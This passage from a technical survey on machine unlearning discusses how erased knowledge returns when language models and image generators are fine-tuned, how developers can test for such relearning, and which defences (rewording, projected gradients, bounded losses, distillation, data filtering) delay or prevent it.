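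In a third test, they took sentences from a removed biochemistry article about the enzyme ACE and replaced the informative words with nonsense, so that the enzyme's "family of metalloproteases" became a "family of stalactites". Training the model on these altered sentences almost fully restored its answers about the article. Training on nonsense questions in the form of the test questions restored less, so recovery seems to depend on matching the form of the erased text rather than that of the test. However, the altered sentences still contained "ACE" and other names from the original, so they also shared some of its topic.

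In Fazel and colleagues' embeddings, the forgotten facts returned mainly through shared subject matter, meaning the entities they had in common with the training facts. The lists for relations, which every fact of one type shares, contributed little. The two results are compatible if gradient overlap is the underlying cause. Shared form would then matter most where an edit has mainly suppressed a form of words, and shared subject matter where it has mainly moved the representation of a subject. A developer should therefore test with both kinds of data.

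### Subtracting what a retrained model would regain

A model that never saw the erased material may still answer some questions about it better after fine-tuning. It may learn how such answers usually look, or infer the missing facts from related ones. An edited model's improvement therefore suggests incomplete erasure only if it is larger than the improvement of a model that never saw the material. The test has four steps.

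1. Measure recall of the erased items in the edited model and in the retrained reference.
2. Fine-tune both on the same data, with the same settings and order of examples.
3. Measure recall again at regular intervals, since the peak may come before the end.
4. Subtract the reference's gain from the edited model's gain.

With $R$ for recall, $\theta_e$ for the edited model, $\theta_r$ for the reference and a prime for the weights after fine-tuning, the excess recovery is

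$$\big[R(\theta_e')-R(\theta_e)\big]-\big[R(\theta_r')-R(\theta_r)\big]$$

In the model with two weights, a reference trained from zero on only the correct output for $(0,1)$ also has the weights $(0,1)$. It too rises to 0.36 after training on $(0.6,0.8)$, so the smallest edit has an excess of zero, and its apparent relearning comes only from the new example. The careless edit has an excess of 0.24.

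Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with two other methods after training each edited model on 40 examples from the forget set.

| Model | Rise in recall of erased items | Excess over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.05 | 0 |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

SHRED regained three times as much as the reference, so some of the material probably survived, but far less than with NPO or RMU.

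Reports of relearning tests should give the scores before and after relearning as well as the rise, which is hard to interpret without its starting point. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison on TOFU, SHRED scored 0.055 on the erased items and the reference scored 0.148. If the relearning test began at those levels, SHRED rose by 0.15 and the reference by 0.05, and they ended almost level at 0.205 and 0.198. Some of SHRED's larger rise would then be recovery from having forgotten too much. RMU's model scored 0.823 out of 1 in the same comparison, so it could not have risen by 0.67, and its relearning test must have used a different model or measure.

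Subtracting what the retrained model recovers matters most where facts predict one another. Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts in two knowledge graphs, and the retrained models regained some of them from the facts that remained. Models edited with two existing unlearning methods, GraphDPO and ZeroFisher, regained considerably more. On one graph, GraphDPO's excess over the retrained model was 76 per cent of the knowledge that exact retraining would have removed, and ZeroFisher's was 129 per cent. Immediately after the edit, the GraphDPO model ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the retrained model did, so it would have passed a test at that point.

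Those figures are for a deliberately bad case. Fazel and colleagues tried 48 fine-tuning set-ups and, for each method, reported the worst one at its peak. They chose that set-up using half of a sample of 1,000 deleted facts and measured the excess on the other half, so that searching for the worst case wouldn't inflate the result. A developer who tries several set-ups should split the test items the same way.

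### Why to run both a direct test and a benign one

The test on SHRED fine-tunes the edited model on data that includes some of the forgotten examples. This measures how easily someone who already has part of the material could recover the rest, but only if the scored items differ from the training examples. If they overlap, even a perfect edit will seem to fail, because any model can learn the examples it is trained on.

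A benign test measures whether erased material comes back when a customer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. The developer should check that the fine-tuning data does not contain the erased answers. The data should include text on neighbouring subjects, questions of the same form about other subjects, and data that customers are likely to use.

Fine-tuning on the forget set itself is usually a harsher test than fine-tuning on other data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared equal amounts of fine-tuning data and found that retained or unrelated data restored knowledge more slowly than the forget set did. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance whenever the edit had left the model usable.

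But a model can pass a direct test, which retrains it on material from the forget set, and still recover erased knowledge when trained on harmless data. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training on forget-set questions about the same ten authors restored none of the names. Training on harmless questions about other authors restored most of them, so a developer who ran only the direct test would have approved the edit.

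For dangerous knowledge, the developer can run the direct test on a harmless stand-in, such as invented facts added to the model and then removed by the same method. This avoids spreading the dangerous material and makes it practical to retrain a reference model for comparison.

### Working without a retrained reference

Most developers cannot retrain a large model to use as a reference, but they don't need one to compare two editing methods on the same model. The reference's gain is subtracted from both results, so the gap between NPO and SHRED is 0.32 with or without it.

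A developer can test a single edit with control questions whose answers the model never knew. If the edit removed knowledge of a person, the controls could be about invented people with similar careers, and they should be about as easy to guess as the real questions. If fine-tuning raises the score on the removed person's questions by 0.20 and on the controls by 0.03, most of the 0.20 rise probably comes from knowledge that survived the edit. The controls can't account for facts that the model infers from related knowledge, so the test may overestimate how much knowledge of a well-known subject survived.

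Another option is to build a small reference model, as MUSE does with news articles, and fine-tune it in the same way as the edited model. This tests the editing method more than the particular edit, because knowledge learned from thousands of web pages may behave differently from knowledge the developer has just added.

It also helps to test the unedited model, which gives an upper limit. If an edited model returns to the unedited model's level after a few training steps, the edit almost certainly hid the material rather than erasing it. The number of steps needed is also informative if every run uses the same settings.

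### Looking inside the model

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of relearning by running the same texts through the original and edited models, recording the internal signals in each layer, and comparing the two sets in four ways.

- *PCA similarity.* Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the signals vary most. The measure is the cosine of the angle between that direction in the two models, so 1 means no change.
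- *PCA shift.* This records how far the centre of the signals has moved, within the plane of the original model's two main directions. Averaging the distance moved over all layers gives a single number, the mean PCA distance.
- *Centred kernel alignment (CKA).* This compares the overall arrangement of the signals, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.
- *Fisher information.* This is the measure of each weight's importance that FisherEdit uses.

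They used these to distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to Yi 6B for 100 successive removal requests at different learning rates, then trained each resulting model on the forget set again. The table shows the results for two of the learning rates.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten texts | Accuracy, retained texts | Mean PCA distance, forgotten texts |
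|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Low rate, edited | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Low rate, relearned | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 |
| High rate, edited | 0.0 | 0.0 | 133 |
| High rate, relearned | 2.1 | 1.8 | 105 |

Both edits seem to have destroyed the model, but their internal distances differed before any relearning, and the model with the smaller distance recovered completely. A model's knowledge can therefore remain intact even when its accuracy drops sharply.

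At the high rate, however, the signals for retained texts had moved almost as far (121) as those for forgotten texts, so the whole model had collapsed. The large distance is therefore not evidence of a good edit. An edit that removes only its target should change the signals for forgotten texts a lot and those for all other texts only a little.

Xu and colleagues came closest to this with WAGLE, a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9 to 27.8 and rose only to 31.5 after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The distance was 26.0 for forgotten texts and 8.4 for retained ones. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is appropriate because they fine-tuned only on retained or unrelated data. The edit also lowered accuracy on the retained texts by 14 points.

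No fixed distance separates hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge. A milder WAGLE edit had a distance of 11.8 and regained only 9 points after training on retained texts. The gradient ascent model in the table, at nearly the same distance (11.5), recovered fully after training on the forget set. Whether material returns depends on both the fine-tuning data and the state of the model.

These measures are also too coarse for a small removal. A reference model whose training data differs from the original's only in one person's records should have nearly the same internal signals as the original on most texts, so a perfect edit and a failed one would both produce a CKA close to 1. The diagnostics are most useful to a developer making many edits, as an early warning that the model is starting to collapse, but they cannot replace fine-tuning as a test of whether erased material comes back.

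Xu and colleagues also warn about privacy tests that use a text's probability to infer whether the model was trained on it. After the high-rate edit, relearning raised the success of one such test from 26.1 to 74.5, above the original model's 70.8, although the model could still do almost nothing. The test had detected a difference in probabilities between two groups of texts, which need not reflect usable memory.

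### When nothing comes back

A model that fails to relearn the erased material may be too damaged to learn. The high-rate model in the table appears to resist relearning only because of such damage. The fine-tuning data should include a few new, harmless facts as a check. If the model can't learn those either, its failure to relearn the erased material isn't evidence that the material was deleted.

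The test may also have been too small. Yoon and colleagues' scores move in steps of one tenth, which suggests ten target names. If none of ten names returns, the true rate of recovery could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Scoring only exact answers can hide a partial return. At 35 steps, 70% of the answers in Yoon and colleagues' test contained the author's exact name, but GPT-4o judged that all of them had recovered it. Probabilities can reveal a return even earlier. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) analyses how later training reverses safety training. In its formula, the effect of a training step on the probability $p$ of a behaviour is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a very improbable behaviour changes slowly at first. If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a forgotten answer by 20, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.83,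 which any test would detect. A probability of 0.001 becomes 0.02, so the answer will hardly ever appear in the model's text, although the same amount of further training would raise its probability to about 0.29. Recording the probability of the erased answer at every check takes little work and shows whether it is rising.

When fine-tuning fails to restore erased material, different settings might have succeeded. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, LoRA restored names faster than training all the weights, but it used a learning rate 50 times higher. Testing with prompts alone is not enough, because fine-tuning can recover material that prompts do not. Xu and colleagues found that once an edit had made the whole model collapse, attack prompts, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to recover the material, while fine-tuning succeeded. A developer can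 report only that the material did not return under the listed data, settings and number of steps. Anyone who later fine-tunes the model on a different kind of data needs to run the test again.

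## Preventing relearning

Developers can try to prevent relearning by changing the data, the update to the weights, the loss or the training process as a whole. The strongest protection so far comes from rebuilding much of the model after the edit, which takes a lot of text and computing time. Defences that need less of both delay the return of erased material, or block it under only some kinds of later training.

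### Rewording the forget set

Yoon and colleagues were able to restore erased names by training on questions of the same form as the forget questions, because the edit had mainly suppressed the stock opening of the answers. Their remedy, syntactic diversification, rewrites the forget questions in many forms before the edit. For example, "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City in 1956?" might become "Kuwait City was the birthplace of which writer in 1956?" When every example has the same form, much of the erasing gradient acts on the words they share. When the forms differ, the examples for one author mainly share the name, so the edit presumably acts more on the name.

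Yoon and colleagues report that rewording consistently suppresses relearning, speeds up forgetting and reduces the loss of utility. Rewording needs only the forget examples, so a developer can add it to a method that uses no retention set. It is less likely to help where relearning of the erased facts happens through shared subject matter, as in knowledge-graph embeddings.

Fast forgetting doesn't mean an edit will last. In the same experiments, a method called SCRUB suppressed the names much sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but training on questions of the same form then restored them completely.

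### Screening later training data

A company that does its own fine-tuning can also screen the new data. The quickest check is to measure the character-edit similarity between each new example and the forget questions. A slower check is to test whether their gradients in the edited model have a positive dot product. The company can reword the highest-scoring examples instead of discarding them.

When developers screen fine-tuning data, old training data needs the most care. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned edited image classifiers and found that images from the original training set restored more of the erased material than new images of the same kind. A developer who mixes old data into a fine-tune to protect general abilities may therefore undo the edit. Screening also stops working once other people have the weights, because they choose their own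 fine-tuning data.

### Hardening an erased image generator

Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) is applied to an image generator after another method has erased a concept from it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) adapted PGU from image classifiers.

1. Choose "retain concepts" that look like the erased one. Run prompts for them through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
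2. In each layer, find the main directions of these inputs, and keep enough of them to cover a share $\gamma$ of the total. Let $P$ be the projection onto these directions.
3. Train for 100 more steps, removing from each gradient $G$ the part that lies along them:

$$G_\perp = G - GP$$

After an edit with ESD, these steps continue ESD's erasure. After other edits, they train the model to keep generating the retain concepts. PGU therefore needs a small retention set, though one made up only of prompts.

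Aladawi and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model in ten stages on images less and less related to the erased concept. They considered the concept relearned when a classifier found it in at least 30 per cent of the generated images and the CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's. ESD-X edits only the layers that connect the prompt to the image, while ESD-U edits the rest of the network.

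| Erased model | Without PGU | With PGU |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-U, Van Gogh | Returns at stage 6 | Does not return |
| ESD-U, golf ball | Returns at stage 1 | Returns at stage 4 |
| ESD-X, golf ball | Returns at stage 4 | Returns at stage 4 |
| Receler, golf ball | Does not return (peak 20%) | Does not return (peak 25%) |
| UCE, golf ball | Never properly erased | No improvement |

The complete success with Van Gogh was narrow. The peak share of images classified as Van Gogh fell from 71.4 to 28.6 per cent, just below the threshold for counting the style as having returned. If the test used 21 images, which would fit these percentages, one more image classified as Van Gogh would have met the threshold.

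Using pearls, marbles and eggs as retain concepts delayed the return of golf balls until stage 4, while using tennis balls and footballs delayed it only until stage 2. Aladawi and colleagues explain that the layers respond to shape and texture, so the useful retain concepts are those that look like the removed one, whatever their category.

They also say that the projection ensures later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. This does not follow, because the projection restricts only the 100 hardening steps, and a user who later fine-tunes the model can move the weights in any direction. The projection does protect the retain concepts, as null-space editing does. Some of the benefit for ESD may come from the 100 extra steps of erasure, and a run without the projection would show how much. The value of $\gamma$ did affect the result, however. Van Gogh's style returned at stage 8 when $\gamma$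 was 0.3 or 0.9, but did not return when it was 0.5 or 0.7.

Meta-Unlearning, an alternative to PGU, simulates later attacks during the edit and makes related concepts deteriorate if someone tries to recover the erased one. It takes about two hours, compared with about six minutes for PGU, and uses more than three times as much memory.

### Losses that allow for later training

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, changed the loss itself. Their method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions $A$ and $B$ with their average $M$:

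$$\mathrm{JSD}(A\,\|\,B)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,M)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) cannot exceed $\ln 2$. The erasing loss trains the model to answer "No idea", and the retention loss keeps its outputs on a retention set close to those of the original model.

The advantage appears at the start of the edit. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The total size of the erasing gradient with respect to the logits is $2(1-q)$ for KL and

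$$q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

for JSD. At $q=0.001$ these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retention loss has no gradient at the start, so it cannot resist the large first steps that KL takes. JSD starts gently and lets the two losses grow together.

After 400 steps of JensUn, fine-tuning on other topics or on the retention set brought back little of the erased knowledge, and fine-tuning on part of the forget set brought back little of the rest. This resistance may come from the long training that a stable loss permits. The gradient formula explains it less directly than it explains why the model stays usable. JensUn teaches a fixed refusal, and Yoon and colleagues found that models taught to refuse regained names especially fast, which is a reason to test JensUn with questions of the same form as the forget set.

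Fazel and colleagues' method for knowledge-graph embeddings, KAU, accounts for later training in its loss. At each step, it samples a plausible set of future training facts and calculates how training on them would change the weights. It then applies the forgetting loss to the forgotten fact's current score or its predicted score after that training, whichever rates the fact as more likely to be true. A second term keeps the scores of other facts near their old values, so later training has less to repair.

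KAU reduced excess recovery, meaning recovery beyond that of the retrained reference model, by 46 to 63 per cent on one knowledge graph and by 50 to 82 per cent on another, compared with the strongest existing method for such graphs. It also preserved the retained facts better. KAU's calculation relies on the simple structure of knowledge-graph embeddings, so it does not carry over easily to a language model.

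In the two-weight model, if the developer expects later training on $(0.6,0.8)$, the safe edit is to set the weights to $(0,1.75)$. The output for that input is then already correct, so training on it changes nothing. But if the training also includes $(0,1)$, only the original weights $(1,1)$ fit both inputs, so the erased output returns in full regardless of the edit. A retrained reference would reach the same weights, so this recovery would not count as a failure of the edit, even though the model would again produce the erased output.

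### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

A model can quickly relearn removed knowledge even when its outputs are almost identical to those of a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained on the same reference outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The copy's faster relearning must therefore have come from what its old weights still contained.

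This suggests editing the model and then using distillation, which trains a fresh model to match the edited model's outputs. Distillation slowed relearning after all three erasing methods tested, but it worked less well when the edit was poor. In a test that removed multiplication and division, RMU kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, and distillation helped it less than it helped a method that kept 80 per cent.

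Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights and $\beta$ scales them. At $\alpha=0$ the student is the edited model, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a fresh one. Distillation then runs until the student regains 95 per cent of the edited model's performance on retained material, or has seen the pretraining data once.

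Damaging the weights more made the removed knowledge harder to relearn, but the model then needed more repair. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at $\alpha=0.2$, while arithmetic required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining took and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) builds on the same operation, repeatedly mixing the weights with random ones.

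UNDO's results were less impressive on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. It slowed the relearning of the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation to repair the model, as they used text amounting to just 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining corpus.

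UNDO needs a retention set for the edit and a large body of unlabelled text for the repair, so it does not suit a developer who has neither. But many companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they can get much of the benefit by making the edit before distilling.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use noise for a different purpose in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They add it to the model's internal signals for retained questions, so that a stray word from the forget set does not disrupt a harmless answer. The robustness in the title refers to retained knowledge, not to resistance to relearning.

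### Filtering before pretraining

The earliest defence is to filter unwanted material out of the training data before pretraining, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. The experiments on Korean and arithmetic support the idea on a small scale, since models trained on filtered data were the target for the other defences.

Filtering suits a hazard that the developer can name in advance, such as biological weapons. It can't be used to meet a deletion request that arrives after training. It also requires the developer to sort the whole corpus, which Lee, Foote and colleagues consider impractical to do precisely. Someone who has the filtered material can still teach it to the model.

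### The conflict between staying close and forgetting for good

Methods that protect other capabilities without data often keep the weights near their old values. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the removal methods that moved the weights least were the most vulnerable to relearning. They removed 500 unusual photographs of airplanes from a small image classifier, then fine-tuned it on the retained photographs alone. With several methods, accuracy on the removed photographs rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100, while a reference model retrained without them stayed at about 50.

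They then deliberately moved the weights away from their original values. One method added random noise to every weight, then trained the model on the retained data to repair it. Another rewarded distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, which makes the evidence stronger than a correlation. The pattern also held for a larger classifier and two other datasets. However, accuracy on new images fell, and it was lowest for the most resistant methods.

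The evidence is still limited to small classifiers and unusual individual photographs, with up to 100 epochs of training on the retained data after an original run of 300 epochs. TAR, a defence designed for language models, did not protect these classifiers, so these results may not carry over to language models either.

Distance from the original weights does not by itself protect a model from relearning. In the two-weight example, the careless edit lies further from the original weights than the smallest edit does (1.12 against 1), yet the same fine-tuning brought back more of the erased output. Singh and colleagues also credit JensUn with both smaller changes to the model and strong resistance to relearning. A short distance is still a reason to test the model harder, but evaluators can't treat a long distance as proof that the knowledge was deleted.

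AEGIS, which penalises distance, has not been tested for relearning after the edit. Li and colleagues argue that it avoids relearning because it uses no retention data that could reintroduce the concept. That argument concerns leakage during the edit, and their main experiments test the finished model only against prompt attacks.

Another group has since found AEGIS weak against a different attack (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*). They left the weights and prompt unchanged and searched for a starting noise image that brings the erased concept back. Averaged over six concepts, the attack succeeded against AEGIS 97.3 per cent of the time, the highest rate against any of the nine methods tested. The search starts from a real picture of the concept, which supplies some of the information, but the result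 suggests that much of the concept survives in the weights.

Moving the weights far from their original values damages everything the model knows, and both Siddiqui and colleagues and Lee, Foote and colleagues used large amounts of data to restore what they wanted to keep. A developer without such data has to keep the weights close to the original and accept a higher risk of relearning. The edited model itself might be used to generate text for this restoration, much as in generative replay, but neither study tested this.

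### Whether compression restores erased knowledge

Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to the nearest of a few allowed values. This rounding can cancel a small edit. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, an edit that moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 is lost because both round to 0.5, but an edit that moves it to 0.58 survives because 0.58 rounds to 0.6.

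Published results conflict on whether lowering a model's precision restores removed knowledge. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which it recovered knowledge from language models edited with several methods. Their own tests of JensUn at 8 and 4 bits recovered little or no removed knowledge. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, accuracy on the removed photographs stayed the same until the precision approached 8 bits, when the whole model failed. Xu and colleagues made language models collapse, and compression did not restore them.

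The size of the edit probably explains much of this. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that in a very large model each weight moves only slightly, so rounding can return it to its old value. If so, edits that stay close to the original model are the most likely to be undone by rounding. A developer should test the model in the exact format users will receive. A model that passes may still regain the knowledge through fine-tuning, which restored knowledge in two settings where compression did not.

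### Edits that later training does not reach

Resistance to attacks does not predict resistance to fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues also developed an erasure method, CeFlune, which finds the few parts of an image generator that respond most to a concept and retrains only those. Five kinds of attack had an average success rate of 23.7 per cent against CeFlune, the lowest for any of the nine methods.

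Six models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased were then retrained on 2,000 images in that style, using LoRA. Before this retraining, 99 per cent of CeFlune's images for Van Gogh prompts lacked the style. That share fell to 6.5 per cent after 50 steps and to zero after 100. For AdvUnlearn, an older method, it fell from 92 to 72.5 per cent after 100 steps. The other four models ended between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent.

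This direct test had no retrained reference, so CeFlune's result of zero does not prove that the style had survived the edit. The comparison between methods is still fair because all six models received the same training.

AdvUnlearn's advantage may come from where its edit is. In a separate experiment on parachutes, Li, Liu and colleagues list the edit as six modules with 7.09 million weights, which matches a single layer of the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. The LoRA training changed only the image network, so it may have left the edit unchanged. If so, fine-tuning the text encoder as well, or replacing it with the original, could bring the style back.

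Aladawi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for ESD. Van Gogh's style returned after ESD-U, which changes the weights that ordinary fine-tuning also changes, but not after ESD-X. The golf ball concept returned after both methods, so editing other weights helps with only some concepts.

### Repeating the test after release

No defence holds against every kind of later training, so the developer should repeat the relearning test whenever the model is fine-tuned, merged with another, distilled or compressed. The developer should first question the new model directly, then fine-tune a disposable copy to see whether the erased answers have become easier to bring back.

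The test questions must stay out of the edit, the reworded forget set and all later training data. Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every rewording of the question. With 15 rewordings, this standard raised the measured recall of edited models by up to 43 per cent, so testing with a single wording can make an edit look much more effective than it is.

The developer should also decide in advance what result will trigger a new edit, because it is tempting to explain away a bad score when a release is due. One workable rule is to edit again if recall of the erased items rises ten percentage points more than recall of the control questions. With 100 questions in each group and about 10 per cent answered correctly, the difference has a standard error of about four points, so a gap of ten is unlikely to be chance. For a home address or a step in making a weapon,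 one confirmed answer should be enough to trigger a new edit.

When the rule is met, the developer can return to the last version that passed and filter its prompts while preparing a new edit. Repeating the old edit may only suppress the same words again, so the forget set should include the kinds of questions that brought the material back. Any test questions added to the forget set should be replaced with new ones in the test.

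Once a developer publishes the weights, they can no longer do any of this. Testing before release therefore needs to cover all the likely kinds of fine-tuning, and material that would be dangerous if the model relearned it needs stronger protection than an edit alone.
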